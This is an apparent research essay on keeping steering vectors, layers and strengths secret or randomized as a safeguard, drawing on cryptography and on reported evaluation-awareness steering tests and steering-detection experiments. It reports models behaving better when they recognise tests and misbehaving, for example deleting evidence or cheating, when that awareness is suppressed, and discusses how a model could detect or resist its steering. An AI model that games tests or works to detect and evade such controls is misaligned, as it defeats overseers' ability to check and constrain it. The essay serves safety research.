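# Secret and randomized steering vectors, layers and strengths as a safeguard

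## Activation steering as a safeguard, and what could be kept secret

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves without retraining it. While the model runs, its operator adds a list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activations. Depending on the vector, this can make the model write more formally or refuse more requests, for example. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has used the technique in pre-release safety tests since 2025. In June 2026 it also listed steering vectors among the restrictions on a public product, but changed its approach two days later.

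As a protection against a model's own misbehaviour, steering has an obvious weak point. The model under restraint is the same system that computes with the altered activations, and if it has information about the intervention it may be able to detect it, or to keep its behaviour unchanged in spite of it. One response is to withhold the information: keep the vectors secret, or pick vectors, layers and strengths at random. Whether anyone arguing that a system is safe may lean on the model's ignorance depends on what exactly the model does not know. ("Know" here means only that the information is available to the model's computation and can affect its output.)

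### How steering works

Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. For each token, the model holds a vector *h* of thousands of numbers. Each layer reads *h*, computes an update and adds it to *h*, so *h* is a running sum of the layers' updates, which researchers call the residual stream. Later layers work from this sum, so anything an operator adds at one layer reaches all the layers after it.

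Steering makes one such addition by hand. At a chosen layer ℓ the operator replaces the activation with

*h*_ℓ + α*v*

where *v* is the steering vector and the number α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model's state towards whatever *v* represents and a negative α pushes it away, which Anthropic calls inhibiting the vector. Layers do not all represent a property in the same way, so operators normally add a vector at the layer from which they took it.

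The usual source of *v* is a set of contrastive pairs: matched prompts that differ in one property. The researcher runs both prompts of each pair through the model, records the activations at layer ℓ, subtracts one from the other and averages the differences over all *n* pairs:

*v* = (1/*n*) Σ (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻)

For example, a toy model's residual stream might have three numbers per token. We give it two pairs of prompts, and in each pair the first prompt describes a test and the second describes an ordinary conversation. If the activations are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) for the first pair, and (3, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 1) for the second, then subtracting within each pair gives (2, 0, −1) and (2, −2, 1). The mean of these differences is *v* = (2, −1, 0). Its third number is 0 because the third numbers of the two differences, −1 and 1, cancel. Averaging keeps what the pairs have in common and removes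 some of what is specific to each.

Now a new prompt produces *h* = (1.5, 0.5, 1). The dot product of *h* with *v*, a rough measure of how test-like the state is, is 2.5. With α = −0.5, the steered state is (0.5, 1, 1) and the dot product is 0. With α = −1, the state is (−0.5, 1.5, 1) and the dot product is −2.5, so the state is now as far on the conversation side as it originally was on the test side. If the push is too strong, the activations leave the range that the later layers can use, and the output becomes nonsense.

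Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent (many papers write "feature"), and researchers label it by looking at the text on which it is active. To steer with a latent, they use its direction as *v*.

### Test instrument and standing safeguard

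Developers can use steering to test a model before release, or leave it on in deployment as a safeguard. Nearly all the published evidence is about testing, where steering has targeted evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, good test results overstate how well it will behave in use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment built to offer a tempting shortcut. Adding one line to the prompt, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark, cut the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

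A developer who sees a gap like that can subtract a "this is a test" vector and rerun the evaluation. If the model still behaves well, that is some evidence that its good behaviour did not depend on recognising the test.

When steering is a standing safeguard, the vector stays in place while the model serves real users and has to keep the model's behaviour within bounds in every conversation. If the safeguard fails, the model carries out the harmful act, whereas a failure of steering in testing gives the developer false reassurance and may lead them to release a model they should have held back. A deployed model also runs under steering far more often than a model in testing, so information about the steering has more chances to leak.

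### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports the first of the company's steering tests. (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model.) The researchers chose fourteen vectors that they had some reason to connect with evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse autoencoder latents, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrastive prompts, which the card prints in full; one pair contrasts "The following is a fictional scenario" with "The following is a real scenario". Each of these four vectors was computed from a single pair of prompts, so the cancelling in the toy example did not occur.

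The researchers inhibited the vectors one at a time, at every token position. They tuned the strengths by hand to get the largest visible effect that left the output coherent, and used a weaker setting for long conversations than for single prompts. Anthropic's account of the method explains how they scaled the vectors but doesn't give the layer number or numerical strengths.

The main test used 100 prompts that offered the model a chance to misbehave in its own interest, for example by deleting evidence before a compliance scan. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 remarked that it might be in a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Every vector reduced these remarks. Some also raised the rate of misaligned actions, which stayed between zero and 5% for most vectors and reached 8–9% at most. Steering with ten random latents of the same length, as a control, reduced the remarks less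 and produced no misaligned actions, so the effect did not come only from disturbing the model. The highest rate with steering was still below the roughly 11% of the older Claude Sonnet 4 without steering.

Results varied considerably by scenario. On 50 research-sabotage prompts, misaligned actions rose from zero to a few percent (one or a few cases), and on prompts about financial crimes they stayed at zero. An earlier training snapshot of the same model reacted more strongly to steering. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, but acknowledged that some vectors might represent both test awareness and ethical conduct. It also considered whether steering had simply degraded the model's reasoning in its published example, where the steered model deleted the files without deliberating.

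For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic again combined contrastive vectors and latents, this time at the middle layer only. Tim Hua, who also works on steering against evaluation awareness, discussed the results on the Alignment Forum. The model mentioned tests less often, and its misalignment rates hardly changed. Hua thought Anthropic should have reduced the mentions further, perhaps to zero, by steering at several layers at once and optimising the choice of layers. A reply to his post objected that a vector can stop a model from talking about tests without stopping it from recognising them. I think this objection is important, because the main evidence that the steering worked is how often the model mentions tests.

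The same objection applies to Claude Opus 4.6, the model for which Anthropic disclosed its settings most fully. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model lists four contrastive vectors, one of them an average over many system prompts from a 2025 paper by Hua and colleagues. The researchers took each vector from the residual stream at all layers and applied a single scaling factor, so that a strength of 1.0 matched the average length of an activation at the middle layer. They then inhibited the vectors at a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest they could use before the model's output became odd. The controls were vectors from pairs unrelated to alignment, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

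Only one of the four vectors had much effect. It contrasts an assistant "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation" with an assistant in conversation with a user. Anthropic inhibited it in automated audits, in which another model plays out long scenarios with the model under test. This reduced the model's remarks about testing and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mostly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misalignment stayed near zero under every vector. Anthropic offers two possible explanations. Opus 4.6 may be somewhat more open to misuse in real conditions than the tests suggest, or suspicion of a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse anywhere, in which case the steering removed a working defence. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, says the second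 explanation should not be hard to test. He also notes that the steering reduced spoken awareness of testing but, on at least some measures, had little effect on unspoken awareness.

Anthropic repeated the exercise on Claude Opus 4.7 with three contrastive vectors and found a slightly larger rise in deception than in earlier models, though still modest. The UK AI Security Institute ran a replication on GLM-5, an open-weight model. These experiments compare steered runs with unsteered ones, or meaningful vectors with random ones. None of the comparisons described here varies what the model knows about the steering, so they cannot show whether secrecy had any effect.

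On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released its latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are two versions of one underlying model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Both voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites the new system card, in which a judge using the model's internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a specific choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour. Steering is one of the few ways to get such an estimate, and the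 need for it is growing.

### Steering in deployment

No developer has publicly said that it relies on steering kept secret from its own model. This is only weak evidence that none does, since a developer with such a safeguard would have a reason not to announce it.

The nearest public case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports that the original system card announced limits on the model's help with building advanced AI, for instance with training infrastructure. According to the article, the methods listed in the card were prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains a model by adjusting a small number of its weights. In Hacker News' *System Card* thread, a commenter quoted a passage stating that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that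 they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Data Science Dojo.

The plan met with strong objections, and Anthropic changed it within 48 hours, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Requests of this kind now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, dated June 11, Anthropic acknowledges that an earlier edition described the initial version of these safeguards. For Fable 5.2, Help Net Security describes classifiers that block risky requests in cybersecurity and biology and pass them to another model.

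In the Fable 5 case, the steering was kept secret from users. It was meant to make the model less useful for certain work, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it depended on the model not knowing about it. Anthropic also named the method in a public document on the day of release. The case shows that a large developer was willing to put steering into a product, but not whether steering still works on a model that has learned of it.

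### Safety cases and the three levels of secret

A safety case, long used for nuclear plants and railways, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The author breaks a top-level claim into smaller claims and supports each with tests, analysis or stated assumptions. For a steered model, the top-level claim might be that the model will not sabotage code inside the company that runs it. A smaller claim would be that steering keeps the rate of sabotage attempts under some limit, supported by test results. These results carry over to deployment only if the deployed model is no better able to resist the steering than the tested model was. If the tested model knew nothing about the vectors, the argument assumes that they stay secret from the deployed model, whether or not the author says so.

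"The steering is secret" is too vague to serve as that assumption, because it can refer to any of three things.

- **The scheme** is the method as a whole: how the developer derives the vectors, where it adds them and how it makes any random choices.
- **The distribution** is the set of possible vectors, layers and strengths, with the probability of each.
- **The draw** is the particular vector, layer and strength in use at a given time.

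Suppose a developer prepares four vectors, allows ten layers and three strengths, and picks one combination at random for each conversation. That description is the scheme. The distribution is the list of all 4 × 10 × 3 = 120 specific combinations, each with probability 1/120. The draw is the combination used for the whole of one conversation, which might be the second vector at layer 31 with strength α = −0.08. A model could have a description of the scheme without the list of combinations, or have the list without information about which combination is in use.

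These secrets also differ in how they leak and how much work it takes to replace them. A scheme tends to end up in papers, system cards and code, and replacing it requires designing and testing a new safeguard. The distribution is stored in configuration files, and changing it takes less work, though the developer still has to test the new one. A leaked draw stops being useful once the next draw replaces it, provided that the next draw does not depend on it.

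Anthropic's tests show how little may remain secret in practice. For Opus 4.6, the company published the scheme, the sources of the vectors, the layers and the strength. The settings were fixed, so there was no random draw to keep secret. Anthropic did not publish the vectors' numerical values, but anyone with access to the model's weights could recompute them from the prompts. Opus 4.6's public web training data is unlikely to include the earlier Sonnet 4.5 system card, because it ended in May 2025, four months before that card appeared. Later models may have been trained on the cards if their data include the web of 2026, and a model with a search tool can look them up.

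Developers also have limited means of checking what a model has learned. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report allows that models may understand their testing and monitoring better than researchers believe. A safety argument that assumes a model doesn't know something therefore needs evidence for that assumption. Showing that a model doesn't know a draw made seconds ago takes quite different evidence from showing that it doesn't know a published method. An assessor has to decide, for each of the scheme, the distribution and the draw, whether the argument may assume the model doesn't know it.

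## Kerckhoffs's principle and what counts as a key

Kerckhoffs's principle, as now understood, is that a system's security must rest on the key alone, and that everything else counts as public knowledge. The key is the small piece of information, such as a word or a number, that picks out one way of enciphering from all those the system allows. The principle comes from *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), in which the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that military commanders could use among themselves for years. The best known is that the system must not need secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

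His reasons were practical. Many people in an army hold its codebooks, tables and cipher machines, so any engagement involving one of them could compromise the system, even if nobody is corrupt. He recalls that during Napoleon's war in Spain a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. After such a loss an army has to prepare and distribute a new codebook, whereas two officers can agree on a new key in a moment. Kerckhoffs also wanted military schools to teach codebreaking openly, because he thought that only officers trained in it would avoid the mistakes that reveal a key.

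The American mathematician Claude Shannon made the same assumption in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), and cryptographers usually quote his version as "the enemy knows the system". Shannon compares cipher design to a game with two moves, in which the designer chooses a system and the codebreaker, knowing that choice, picks a method of attack. A designer should therefore judge a cipher by how much work the best possible attack would take, not the best attack found so far. Shannon observes that many ciphers withstood every known method and then fell to a new one. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, argues more generally that each secret in a security system is a place where the system can break, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

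Machine-learning researchers adopted the rule in work on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that a defender cannot reasonably assume that the algorithm will stay secret. They allow the defender to keep a small amount of information secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. They also accept random choices that the system makes afresh at every run, as long as evaluators assume that the attacker knows the distribution.

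Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the steering method and the distribution from which settings are drawn are part of the system, and only the draw itself can serve as a key. A safety case that follows the principle would assume that the model knows the method and every possible combination of vector, layer and strength, but not which combination is in use. Anthropic's settings for Claude Opus 4.6 were fixed, so they contained no key in this sense.

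### The vector, the layer and the strength as keys

A randomly chosen steering vector, layer and strength can be secret and still make a poor key. A good key has many possible values, all about equally likely. Its holder can replace it easily, nobody can compute it from the rest of the system, and using it does not reveal it.

The layer and the strength both have few possible values. Anyone who has the model's architecture knows how many layers there are, and only some are suitable for steering. The strength has an upper limit, and Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 close to it, so a value near the limit is a good first guess for another developer's setting.

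Few vectors have the intended effect, although vectors look more promising as a secret because a space of thousands of dimensions has so many directions. Even the four vectors Anthropic chose for Opus 4.6 differed widely in effectiveness. A developer who finds such differences will want to use the best vector more often, which makes the choice easier to guess. If one of eight vectors is used half the time, an attacker who guesses that vector will be right half the time instead of one time in eight.

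Steering compares best with the ciphers of 1883 in how easily the key can be replaced. Kerckhoffs disagreed with some of his contemporaries, who argued that a weak cipher would do because wartime orders matter for only three or four hours and the key can change at any time. He replied that some messages stay important for longer, and that breaking one message exposes every other message under the same key. He also thought it a mistake to count on regular key changes during the upheavals of a long campaign, and called the freedom to change keys essential but "a deceptive advantage". Software largely removes the difficulty of changing keys regularly, since a program can draw a new vector, layer and strength for every conversation. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the requirement of a replaceable key, which a random draw can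 meet.

A developer who replaces the whole distribution has to test the new steering draws, because they differ in their effects. Running 100 prompts once under each of the 120 combinations in the earlier example takes 12,000 runs. The user of a good cipher, by contrast, can pick a new key without testing it, because the designers made all keys about equally strong.

The hardest requirement of a key for a steering vector to meet is that nobody can compute it from the system. A cipher key is generated at random, independently of the cipher, so an opponent can't learn it by studying the cipher. But a steering vector is computed from the model's own activations, so someone with the weights and a description of the scheme may well get a similar vector by writing prompts like the developer's contrastive prompts, even without seeing the originals. A deployed model can't normally run experiments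 on its own weights, but one with wide access to the developer's systems might be able to.

The vector's dependence on the model is hard to remove because it is also what makes the vector work. A developer could add a random component to produce any number of different vectors, but the part that changes the behaviour would be the same in all of them. The developer can also choose the layer and strength at random. Nobody can compute that choice from the model, but experiments on the weights would still reveal which layers are usable and how much strength the model tolerates.

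Shannon proposed a severe test for leakage in ciphers, which measures how hard it is to find the key from a small sample of messages and their enciphered versions. Carlini and colleagues describe a secret that leaks badly, a fixed random vector that a defender adds to a classifier's output. An opponent who knows roughly what the output should be can subtract that from the observed output to obtain the vector.

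Steering also adds a vector, in this case to an internal state. A steered run does not include the unsteered state for comparison, which makes the secret harder to extract than in the classifier example. But the model computes with the altered state, and if the drawn vector, layer and strength stay fixed through a long conversation, they can affect every token in it. Stronger steering changes the behaviour more but also leaves more visible traces in the text. Assessors have to measure separately how much a model can detect about the vector, the layer and the strength, because it may detect one and not the others.

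### How much protection 480 draws give

Suppose a developer has 12 usable layers, 5 strengths and 8 vectors, and picks each combination with equal probability. There are 12 × 5 × 8 = 480 combinations, which is about 8.9 bits, where each bit doubles the number of possibilities. A common cipher key has 128 bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a model could resist the steering only by guessing the exact combination, it would succeed in about one conversation in 480, or roughly 2,080 in a million.

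A short key can still be useful if the attacker gets few guesses. Someone attacking a cipher can copy a message and try keys on their own computers indefinitely, so the key has to be long. A four-digit bank PIN has only 13.3 bits, but it works because the bank blocks the card after a few wrong tries. A steered model may get only one attempt per conversation, and the developer may notice if it fails. Whether 2,080 safeguard failures in a million are tolerable depends on how much harm a single failure can do.

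A more serious flaw in the count is that the model may not need to guess, because one way of keeping its behaviour unchanged may work against many draws. Kerckhoffs made this point about ciphers that replace each letter with a fixed symbol. A correspondent can rearrange the alphabet in a practically incalculable number of ways, but a codebreaker can treat them all as one system and attack them with one procedure. The most common symbol in a long French text most likely stands for *e*, whatever the arrangement.

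Shannon showed that a cipher with many possible keys can still be weak if an attacker can rule out many keys at once. A 26-letter alphabet has about 4 × 10²⁶ arrangements, and a machine trying a million per second would need trillions of years. If each test could rule out half of the remaining arrangements, 88 tests would be enough. Nine such tests would be enough for the 480 steering draws.

How much the count overstates the protection depends on how many draws one response can cover:

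| One response works against | Separate groups of draws | Bits | Conversations in which a fixed response works |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| a single draw | 480 | 8.9 | 0.2% |
| all strengths of one vector at one layer | 96 | 6.6 | 1.0% |
| all strengths and layers of one vector | 8 | 3.0 | 12.5% |
| every draw | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The rows are hypothetical, and only tests on a particular model can show which is most accurate. The lower rows are a worry because all eight vectors might push against the same property, such as recognition of a test. A response that protects the behaviour depending on that property could then work against all eight. But a response that works at one layer may fail at another, where the model represents the property differently.

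The table also shows why a developer gains little by simply increasing the number of possible draws. With 5,000 strengths instead of 5, there would be 480,000 draws, or 18.9 bits. But neighbouring strengths would have almost the same effect, and if one response covers all of them, the number of groups in the second row stays at 96. The number of draws alone doesn't determine how much a draw is worth against the best response, which is a question for game theory.

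*Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026) describes a defence against tampering with a network's parameters. It uses a secret key to reorder and rescale the network's channels (parallel units within a layer). A layer with 64 channels has more than 10⁸⁹ possible orders, far more than the number of possible 128-bit keys. Even so, the paper claims only that the key makes the sensitive parameters harder to find, not that it provides cryptographic secrecy. It acknowledges that simple statistics may reveal rough groups of channels, though not the order within each group.

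### A classifier that keeps only a key secret

*Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018), from the University of Geneva, was an early attempt to build Kerckhoffs's principle into a neural network. The defence shuffles the pixels of each image into an order set by a secret key, then passes the image to an otherwise ordinary classifier trained on images shuffled the same way. The attacker may know the architecture and the training data, and may see which class the system assigns to any image. Only the key and the system's internal values stay hidden.

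Taran and colleagues said that, to their knowledge, this was the first cryptographic formulation of such a defence. But *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Key-based Network* (2018), which also relies on the attacker not knowing a key, had appeared three months earlier.

The Geneva design meets two of the conditions on a key very well. The images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, which allow 784! orders, or about 6,400 bits. The order is also random and independent of the data, so an attacker cannot learn it from the training set. Replacing the key is harder because every new key requires training a classifier for it, and the design is meant to give each classifier its own key, for example in each self-driving car.

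The researchers tested the design on the first 1,000 test images from each of two collections, one of handwritten digits and one of pictures of clothing. On digits, the strongest attacks raised the error rate of an ordinary classifier from 1% to almost 100%, and that of the keyed classifier from 3% to between 9% and 15%. On clothing, they raised the ordinary classifier's error rate from 7.5% to almost 100%, and the keyed classifier's from 11.5% to between 12% and 13.5%. A simpler attack did more damage to the keyed classifier, raising its error rate to 18% on digits and 27.5% on clothing. Without any attack, the keyed classifier made more errors than the ordinary one on both collections.

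These results are encouraging but narrow. The attack images apparently came from standard methods run on ordinary classifiers, so the results only cover an attacker who doesn't adapt to the shuffling. Carlini and colleagues consider such tests of very limited use and want evaluators to attack the specific defence they are evaluating. Taran and colleagues also left out the attacker with full knowledge of the system.

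Their most important assumption is that the attacker cannot see the output of the shuffling step. They write that an attacker who could see it could easily discover the key, so they expect the system to run on protected servers or chips. A developer who uses steering cannot copy this arrangement, because the developer wants to hide the draw from the same network that receives the altered activations and computes with them. Receiving the altered activations does not necessarily let the network identify what has changed, but the Geneva experiments give no evidence about an opponent in that position.

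Later keyed defences had a mixed record. A follow-up, *Defending against adversarial attacks by randomized diversification* (2019), used several classification channels and the same key in training and testing. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reported that a keyed image transformation held up against attackers who had to guess or estimate the key. But *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations* (2022) presented an attack for unknown transformations and used it to invalidate a published key-based defence. *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Encrypted Patch Embeddings* (2023) acknowledged that carefully designed attacks could bypass an earlier key-based defence, and that cryptographic principles alone were not enough. A longer key makes guessing harder but does not stop an attack that works without the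 key.

*The Taboo Trap* (2018), a method for detecting adversarial inputs, comes closer to steering because its key selects which of a network's activation values or ranges the detector checks. If an attacker learns everything, the defender changes the key. Here too, some keys protected better against attacks than others. A developer whose steering draws differ in how well they protect should report the failure rate for the least protective draw as well as the average.

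### Obscurity as an extra layer

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't require a developer to publish the steering vectors. Some people defend security through obscurity, meaning protection that depends on opponents not knowing how a system works. A 2004 post on the blog Financial Cryptography points out that many systems get security this way, and that the skill is knowing when to break the rules. The argument for secrecy in steering is that it takes the developer little effort and may hinder the model a good deal. A model that doesn't know the scheme has to work out what is happening to it before it can respond, and it may have only one conversation to do that.

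*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (Sharad, Truong and colleagues, 2020) compared three defences that randomise an image before it reaches the classifier. Randomness could protect against attackers with little or partial knowledge of the system. Attackers with full knowledge defeated all three defences, but more randomness forced them to use more computation or make larger changes to the image. The paper suggests that randomised classifiers may be safe enough where an attacker has to work in real time or can make only small changes. The same might be true of a steered model in a short conversation, but results on images are not enough to show that.

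The reply is that, in the same experiment, an assessor who had tested only attackers with partial knowledge would have approved defences that failed once the attackers had the details. A leak of the scheme would also affect every conversation at once, and the developer might not notice the leak. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from looking for flaws in the scheme. ARCSI, a French association of cipher specialists, quotes Kerckhoffs's conclusion that a military cipher's value is inversely proportional to the secrecy it requires.

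I think the two positions are compatible as long as the developer doesn't count on the scheme's secrecy when estimating the safeguard's failure rate. The developer can leave the scheme unpublished, show it to auditors in confidence, and test the safeguard on models that have been given the scheme and the distribution. The safety case then uses the failure rate from those tests and doesn't rely on any further protection from secrecy. If the safeguard passes only when the model lacks the scheme, a leak of the scheme counts as a failure of the safeguard, and the developer needs another protection ready in case that happens.

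## What a model can come to know about the steering applied to it

A model can learn about its steering from its training data, which may describe the scheme, and from its activations while it runs, which carry information about the vector, layer and strength drawn. A safety case that follows Kerckhoffs's principle already assumes that the model knows the scheme and the distribution of draws, so it depends mainly on how much the activations reveal about the particular draw.

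Detecting steering and resisting it are different abilities. A model detects steering if it can tell that a vector is present, or which one, and resists it if its behaviour stays the same despite the vector. A standing safeguard still works on a model that detects the steering but cannot resist it. Detection alone can make a test less reliable, however, because if developers steer only in tests, a model that detects steering can infer that it is being tested.

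### Descriptions in the training data and in the prompt

Training documents can teach a model which cues indicate that it is being tested. Hua and colleagues, whose 2025 paper supplied the system prompts for one of Anthropic's vectors, built a model that behaves differently in tests. They first further trained an existing model on documents describing it as a model that wrote type hints (optional notes in Python code about what kind of data a variable holds) during evaluation but not in deployment. According to the documents, a particular cue always meant that it was being evaluated. They then trained the model directly to write type hints in evaluation settings. The finished model wrote them more often in evaluation contexts than in deployment contexts.

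Hua and colleagues then steered this model with a vector they had derived from the original model, as it was before either stage of training. The steered model acted as if it were deployed, even when the cue was present.

The experiment makes the worry about published schemes more plausible without confirming it. The documents gave meaning to an arbitrary cue, and a system card that describes steering could do something similar. But the second stage trained the behaviour directly, so the behaviour was not due to the documents alone. The documents also described evaluation, not steering, so the steering worked on a model that had been given no description of it.

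A model can also receive a description through its prompt, and the evidence for this case concerns steering itself. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, without training it for the task. While the model processed the first exchange of a conversation, they added a vector for a concept such as love or death to its middle layers. They then removed the vector and asked the model whether a concept had been injected. The text of the first exchange was fixed in advance, so it contained no strange outputs from which the model could infer the answer. The only traces of the vector were in the activations the model had stored from that exchange.

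When asked without further explanation, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.3% with an injection and 0.2% without one. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues then added a document explaining how a model could access such traces, and the probability rose to 39.9% with an injection but only to 0.8% without one. With the same question wording, filler text of equal length helped much less, as did a cheerful text about gardening.

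This is the closest thing to a direct test of how much knowing the scheme helps a model, and the effect depends on the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the same kind of document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The wording of the question also matters. When asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient, Qwen was 84% accurate even with filler text, and about as accurate when the prompt wrongly described the intervention as fine-tuning. Qwen seems to have had information that something had changed, but not about the kind of change.

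The model's answers also didn't fully reflect the information inside it. The researchers converted the activations at intermediate layers into predictions of the next word. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, "yes" came close to 100% after an injection, but the last two or three layers weakened this signal. In another test, the model had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine, which takes log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits of information. The predictions at a late layer carried up to 1.66 bits. The remaining 1.51 bits correspond to a choice among about three equally likely concepts. The predictions identified "programming" 99.9% of the time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

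If a developer asks a model whether it is being steered and it says no, this doesn't establish that the information is missing.

### How strong a vector must be to stand out

A steering vector shows up only if it is large compared with the ordinary variation in the activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, turn this idea into a formula. They assume that the activations for similar prompts scatter around a mean in a bell-shaped (Gaussian) pattern, and that steering moves the mean by α*v*. How easily a detector can tell the two situations apart then depends on the signal-to-noise ratio

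SNR = α √(*v*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *v*)

where Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each number in the activation normally varies and how the numbers vary together. If they vary independently, the expression under the root is simple to compute: square each number in *v*, divide it by the variance of the corresponding activation, and add up the results.

The toy model in the first section used the vector *v* = (2, −1, 0). If the first activation has a variance of 4 and the other two have a variance of 1, the expression under the root is 4/4 + 1/1 + 0 = 2, so the SNR is about 1.41α. Detection then rises steeply over a fairly small range of strengths. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate would catch the steering 5% of the time at α = 0.5, 18% at α = 1, 69% at α = 2 and almost always at α = 4.

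For a given length, a steering vector is harder to notice if it points in a direction where the activations already vary a lot. A vector of the same length would have an SNR of 1.12α if it pointed entirely along the first activation, and 2.24α if it pointed entirely along the second, which normally varies less.

The best detector under these assumptions subtracts the activation that the prompt would normally produce, gives more weight to the numbers that vary little, and measures how far the remainder points along *v*. It requires *v* but not the exact strength. Given a list of candidate vectors, which a leaked distribution would supply, it scores each one and picks the one that best explains the shift.

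A real model has less information than this ideal detector, because it receives only the altered activation and has to estimate the normal one. The formula can't predict how well a particular model does this, so Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained several models to do it.

### Models trained to detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open-weight models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They computed vectors for 500 concepts, each by subtracting the mean activation for 152 neutral household words from the activation for a prompt about the concept. In half of the detection examples, they added one of these vectors about two thirds of the way through the layers, at the last token of the prompt, and trained the model to report it and name the concept. Another quarter of the examples paired a vector with a prompt that suggested the wrong concept. The rest had either random noise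 or no vector, and the correct answer was that nothing had been injected. Training took about four hours per model on one graphics processor.

They then tested the models on 121 concepts that were not in the training set, at strengths from 1 to 8.

| Model | Detection before training | Detection after training | Correct concept after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
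| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models claimed to detect a vector when there was none. But zero false alarms in 125 trials, the size of the test set, is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. In a separate test of Gemma 2 9B, in which the token receiving the vector varied, the false-alarm rate was 4–6%.

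The effect of strength was close to what the formula predicts. Gemma 2 9B detected 0% of vectors at a strength of 0.5, 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. These strengths multiply the raw difference in activations, so a strength of 1 adds about as much as a prompt about the concept would. Anthropic's strength of 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.6 is on a different scale, so these results don't show that it is too weak to detect.

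How a developer derives a vector also affects whether the trained model detects it. The researchers built vectors in nine other ways, gave them all the same length, and measured how closely their directions matched those from the training method. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Gemma detected 96% of the vectors from two close variants of the training method, which had similarities above 0.9. It detected 64% of the vectors from a ridge regression, which had a similarity of 0.70. It detected between 1% and 9% of the vectors from each of three methods with similarities below 0.3, and none of the vectors with random directions.

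The detector works only for directions like those in its training data, which seems to help a developer who keeps the method of deriving vectors secret. But a vector different enough to escape detection may also fail to have the intended effect on behaviour. The model's failure to report random directions is also weaker evidence than it seems, because its training rewarded it for ignoring random noise.

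Detection also depended on depth. When the researchers added vectors only a quarter of the way through Gemma, the model became useless as a detector, and in one experiment it reported an injection every time, whether or not there was one. From half depth to 83%, it detected 95–100% of vectors in one of the paper's two sets of figures and 87–91% in the other. Llama 3 8B detected only 35% at half depth but 88% at two thirds, about twice its rate in the main test. The exact rates evidently vary considerably with the set-up. In Gemma, detection stayed between 84% and 93% regardless of which token received the vector.

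### Different vectors, one late signal

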